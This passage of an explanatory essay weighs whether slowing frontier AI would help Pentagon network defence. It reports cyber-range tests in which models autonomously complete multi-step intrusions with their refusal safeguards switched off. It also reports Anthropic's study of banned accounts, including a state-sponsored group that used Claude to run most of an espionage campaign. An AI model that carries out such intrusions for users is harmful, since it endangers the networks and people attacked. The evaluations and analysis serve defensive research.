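The example also assumes that AI speeds up only the finding of flaws, but agents could speed up repairs too. The table shows how the invented backlog changes with different combinations of finding and repair speeds.

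| Invented case | Found per month | Fixed per month | Monthly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the better models | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Better models, then a freeze | 1,000 | 100 | +900 |
| No freeze, and the next model doubles discoveries | 2,000 | 100 | +1,900 |
| No freeze, and the next model doubles discoveries and repairs | 2,000 | 200 | +1,800 |
| Freeze, and existing agents multiply repairs by ten | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
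| No freeze, and new agents multiply repairs by 25 | 2,000 | 2,500 | −500 |

A model that doubles both discoveries and repairs makes the backlog grow faster, because discoveries already outnumber repairs. Defenders who start far behind need AI to help them much more than it helps attackers. But during a freeze on AI ability, the department could still make better use of the agents it already has, and in the table this is enough to stop the backlog from growing.

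Real flaws vary more than these. Most are harmless where they are, one patch may remove several, and a flaw that only defenders know about is less urgent than one an enemy has found. But if Stanton is right about exploit chains, counting flaws one by one understates the danger of a growing backlog. Ten times as many flaws allow roughly a thousand times as many sequences of three, and an attacker can now use an agent to search them.

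Software makers have shown that they can fix flaws much faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quoted Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the developers of the Linux kernel alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But the Pentagon has to test and install each new patch, so AI that writes patches faster shifts work from software makers to the owners of old machines.

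### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has the best public evidence on how quickly AI is improving at cyberattacks. It has models try to break into simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In its April test, "The Last Ones", the model had to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The testers had deliberately left a route through it.

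Human professionals need about 20 hours for that attack, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Amodei cited in June, was the first model to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the institute's view that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. By May a newer version of Mythos had doubled the earlier version's success rate, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It had also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

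On 1 December the institute published a much harder test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026). The target was the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive research. The network had stronger security controls, and the testers had not planted a route in, so the models had to find one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the test and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The test took five months to build, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it.

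| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Blockport |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack* |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack* |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack* |
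| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | Constantin |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Constantin |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The run that made the headlines, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, was the fastest of the 12. At $168 per attempt, attacking 15,000 networks once each, roughly as many as the DODIN contains, would cost about $2.5 million. Any government with a serious intelligence service can afford that, though attacks on real networks would vary far more in duration and success than the runs on this one.

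The conditions mostly favored the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse such work, so the public could not expect the same results. Automated controls were running, but no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively began as intruders who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in.

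Stanton's staff do watch the Pentagon's networks, and the secret ones are separate from the internet, so they would probably be harder for a model to attack in those respects. But Zero Energy was designed with good defensive practice throughout, unlike a network with decades of deferred maintenance. A head start inside the network is also less unrealistic than it sounds, since Stanton himself expects some intruders to get in.

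The results support the claim that newer models make a real difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, though the institute thought it might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or better instructions. By mid-November its successors succeeded every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports smaller but still large gains over Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". If OpenAI had stopped at Sol, attackers would have had to wait for another developer to make a model this capable.

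A slowdown would give the department less time than it needs, however. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a slowdown restored the eight-month pace, the progress that now takes a year would take about 20 months. Rounds gave 2035 as the date for full zero trust in weapon systems, so the department would need far more than the eight months gained for each year of progress.

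### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The institute's tests show what models can do with nobody defending the network, while Anthropic has studied what people try to do with them in practice. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. It then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's profile, how much Claude contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage.

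*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's own summary, mainly concludes that attackers are using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The detailed figures suggest a gradual change. Two-thirds of the users (560) had Claude help write malicious software, a preparatory step, while only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move around inside a network they had broken into.

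Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. They chose these accounts because enough detail was available to classify them, so the percentages don't describe all attackers or even all the accounts Anthropic banned. The score measures how worrying the misuse was and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

The least skilled users drew on about 16 different methods on average and the most skilled on about 20, a smaller gap than one might expect. This agrees with Leiserson's remark that attackers no longer need to be geniuses. The highest-scoring user was a state-sponsored group that had set Claude up to carry out most of an espionage campaign by itself and had broken into government targets in several countries. It used no more methods than many medium-risk accounts.

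All these people used models that were generally available at the time, and Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, after the period had ended. The study therefore supports the argument that attackers can do considerable harm without any further progress. British officials have since seen the same thing outside Anthropic's user base. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

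The NCSC attributed the rise largely to attack software built around AI agents, which criminals and others combine with cheap open models. It said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the rise. Slower AI development would hardly affect these attacks, because the attackers already have the models on their computers, but installing old patches would stop many of the attacks.

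Supporters of a slowdown have a partial answer. Open models trail the frontier, so models that anyone can download may later be able to do roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra can do now. If the frontier slows, open models should eventually slow too, at least where their developers learn from the leaders. A slowdown in 2026 might therefore do more to limit attacks in 2028 than in 2027.

### Proving software free of flaws

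The backlog in the example also stops growing if there are fewer flaws left to find. One way to achieve this is formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program will behave as specified on every permitted input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Experts have been able to do this for decades, but it has usually taken too much work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

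Anthropic and the company Theorem reported in October that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this work as a response to AI that finds flaws easily, which it says has left the standard defenses inadequate. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Each library already had test programs for this purpose, which Anthropic's researchers automatically converted into precise statements of what must never happen. Claude then had to prove those statements.

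A separate program, the Rocq proof checker, checks every step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. When a proof failed because the code was faulty, Claude could repair the code first. It found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

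Some of this would suit old military systems well. The proofs concern compiled code, the form in which a machine runs a program, so a similar method might help where a contractor has lost the original source code. A proof also covers flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching can't do. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the verification company Galois, argued that security might therefore stop depending on a race to fix the next vulnerability. In the invented example, if proofs and the repairs that go with them removed nine-tenths of the undiscovered flaws, and discoveries fell in proportion, to 100 a month, the original engineers could keep up with new discoveries again, but they would still have to work through the existing backlog.

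But the October proofs are narrow. They show that single-threaded test programs built from the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on inputs of up to 64 megabytes when compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors. Old military equipment mostly runs on other processors, and its software probably lacks the ready-made tests that gave the researchers their specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for another verification company, pointed out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They wrote that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Deciding that for a 30-year-old logistics program whose designers have retired could take some investigation.

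A proof of memory safety would not rule out the chain of three minor flaws in the imaginary supply depot, because none of them is a memory error. Even if Claude had proved that the depot's programs would never crash, an attacker could still read the parts database. To prevent that, someone would also have to specify who may see what and prove that the programs enforce those rules.

Program size is another obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, written in April, recommended starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and looking for other measures that would work on larger ones. Claude has since made it more realistic to verify larger programs. But the department would still have to install each verified program, and it may not get around to that, given its deferred maintenance. Quick benefits are most likely to come from verifying the shared open-source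 libraries inside newer military software.

These proofs also complicate the case for a slowdown, because a frontier developer's model made them affordable. Better models would presumably verify more software at a lower cost. But if models stayed at October's level, defenders would still have an enormous amount of code to verify with Claude, enough to keep them usefully occupied for some time.

### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

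An agent that breaks into a network gets a clear sign that it has succeeded. In the blog post that Martin covered in September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, used this to explain why attackers benefit more from AI than defenders. Defensive work often gives an automated system no clear sign of success to learn from. It also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Stanton's infantryman with the dead radio is a military example of the same problem.

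Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He recommended starting with low-risk work, such as summarizing intelligence for human analysts, and judging riskier automation partly by how easily people could reverse it. He wrote that agentic defense was not yet ready to rely on. His own agency was building an agentic system to find and fix weaknesses across government networks.

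If he is right, the table's scenarios in which agents multiply repairs by ten or 25 are some way off, and progress in AI will help attackers more for now, which is an argument for delay. But Chismon attributed the difficulty to accountability and the risk of breaking live systems as well as to immature tools. A delay would give organizations more time to work on these problems, but they could also work on them without one.

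### The Pentagon's reliance on Mythos

American officials were plainest about what defenders would lose when they discussed one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after Amodei refused to supply the military without assurances about domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Barely two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes a former official as saying that "panic set in" after the announcement.

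The NSA got permission to keep using Mythos on an "experimental" basis. Senior NSA officials argued that without it, finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed senior official said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

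The comparison with disarmament is about giving up a model the government already had while rivals kept theirs. A slowdown would leave Mythos in place and delay its successors, so the comparison fits only if China continues and overtakes the United States. It also refers at least as much to attack as to defense, since losing a tool that finds security holes in one's own servers would not usually be called disarmament.

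The episode is good evidence that government defenders value frontier models, since officials kept using one despite their own department's ban. It also suggests that a slowdown isn't the most likely way for them to lose access. In July the Air Force gave contractors until 1 September to remove all Anthropic products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, but within a month it told them to wait. A dispute between one secretary and one company had come closer to ending defenders' access to the model than any proposal to slow frontier AI development. Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, that he was planning for such disputes by building systems that could switch between developers' models.

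### What a temporary advantage for attackers implies

Several current and former officials and executives at an April conference at Vanderbilt University expected attackers to gain from AI before defenders did. "We're going to have a near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged, period," said Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant. Gen. Timothy Haugh, former commander of both US Cyber Command and the NSA, thought the change would hit poorly funded sectors hardest and would require federal help. Part of the problem, Sabin noted, is that flaws are much easier to find and exploit than to patch.

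People on both sides can use this forecast, depending on what they expect to end the attackers' advantage. A slowdown would prolong the dangerous period if ending it depends on better defensive AI, but would help if it depends on repair work, because each stronger model adds to the work before engineers have finished. Repair work looks more important for the Pentagon, because many of its known problems already have a remedy, such as a patch or a replacement, that the department has not installed.

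A developer can give defenders a head start on attackers by letting selected defenders use a finished model before releasing it more widely. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, according to Thesis9. This delays release, not development, so it avoids much of the objection that defenders would lose new tools. But it doesn't bind foreign developers, and its value is limited by how many flaws defenders can fix. In the invented example, defenders with a three-month head start on the better models would find 3,000 flaws and could fix 300 of them.

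### Disagreements over facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts that nobody has measured. The case for a slowdown depends on each new model helping attackers more than it helps people repair old systems, and on rivals not closing the gap quickly. The institute's tests measure attacks with no defenders present, and Anthropic's proofs concern software that the military may not use, so the Pentagon can't answer the question from either. The department could get closer to an answer by giving two successive models the same copy of an old network. For each model, one group of agents would try to break in and another would try to repair the network without disrupting service. Testers would then compare how much the newer model improved at each job.

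People also disagree about whether the department would use a delay to fix its networks. That depends on its budgets and habits, and the record since the 1990s is discouraging. Stanton's promise of "No more" and the repair programs now under way give some reason for hope, but a slowdown would also remove a source of pressure, because officials who expect no stronger model for two years may find it easier to postpone an upgrade by a year.

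The two sides also value different things, so better measurements would not settle everything. The NSA uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks as well as in American ones. A slowdown by all countries might make everyone's networks somewhat safer and everyone's cyberattacks less effective. Someone who mainly wants secure networks would welcome that, but a commander might not. Novotny said at a conference in April that the point of the military, at some scale, is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

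Amodei and Trump could agree on every number in the backlog example and still disagree about a slowdown, because Amodei fears losing control of AI and Trump fears losing to China. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone could accept a few more breaches of military networks in exchange for more time, while someone who thinks that fear is a hoax would reject a slowdown that caused even a small military disadvantage.
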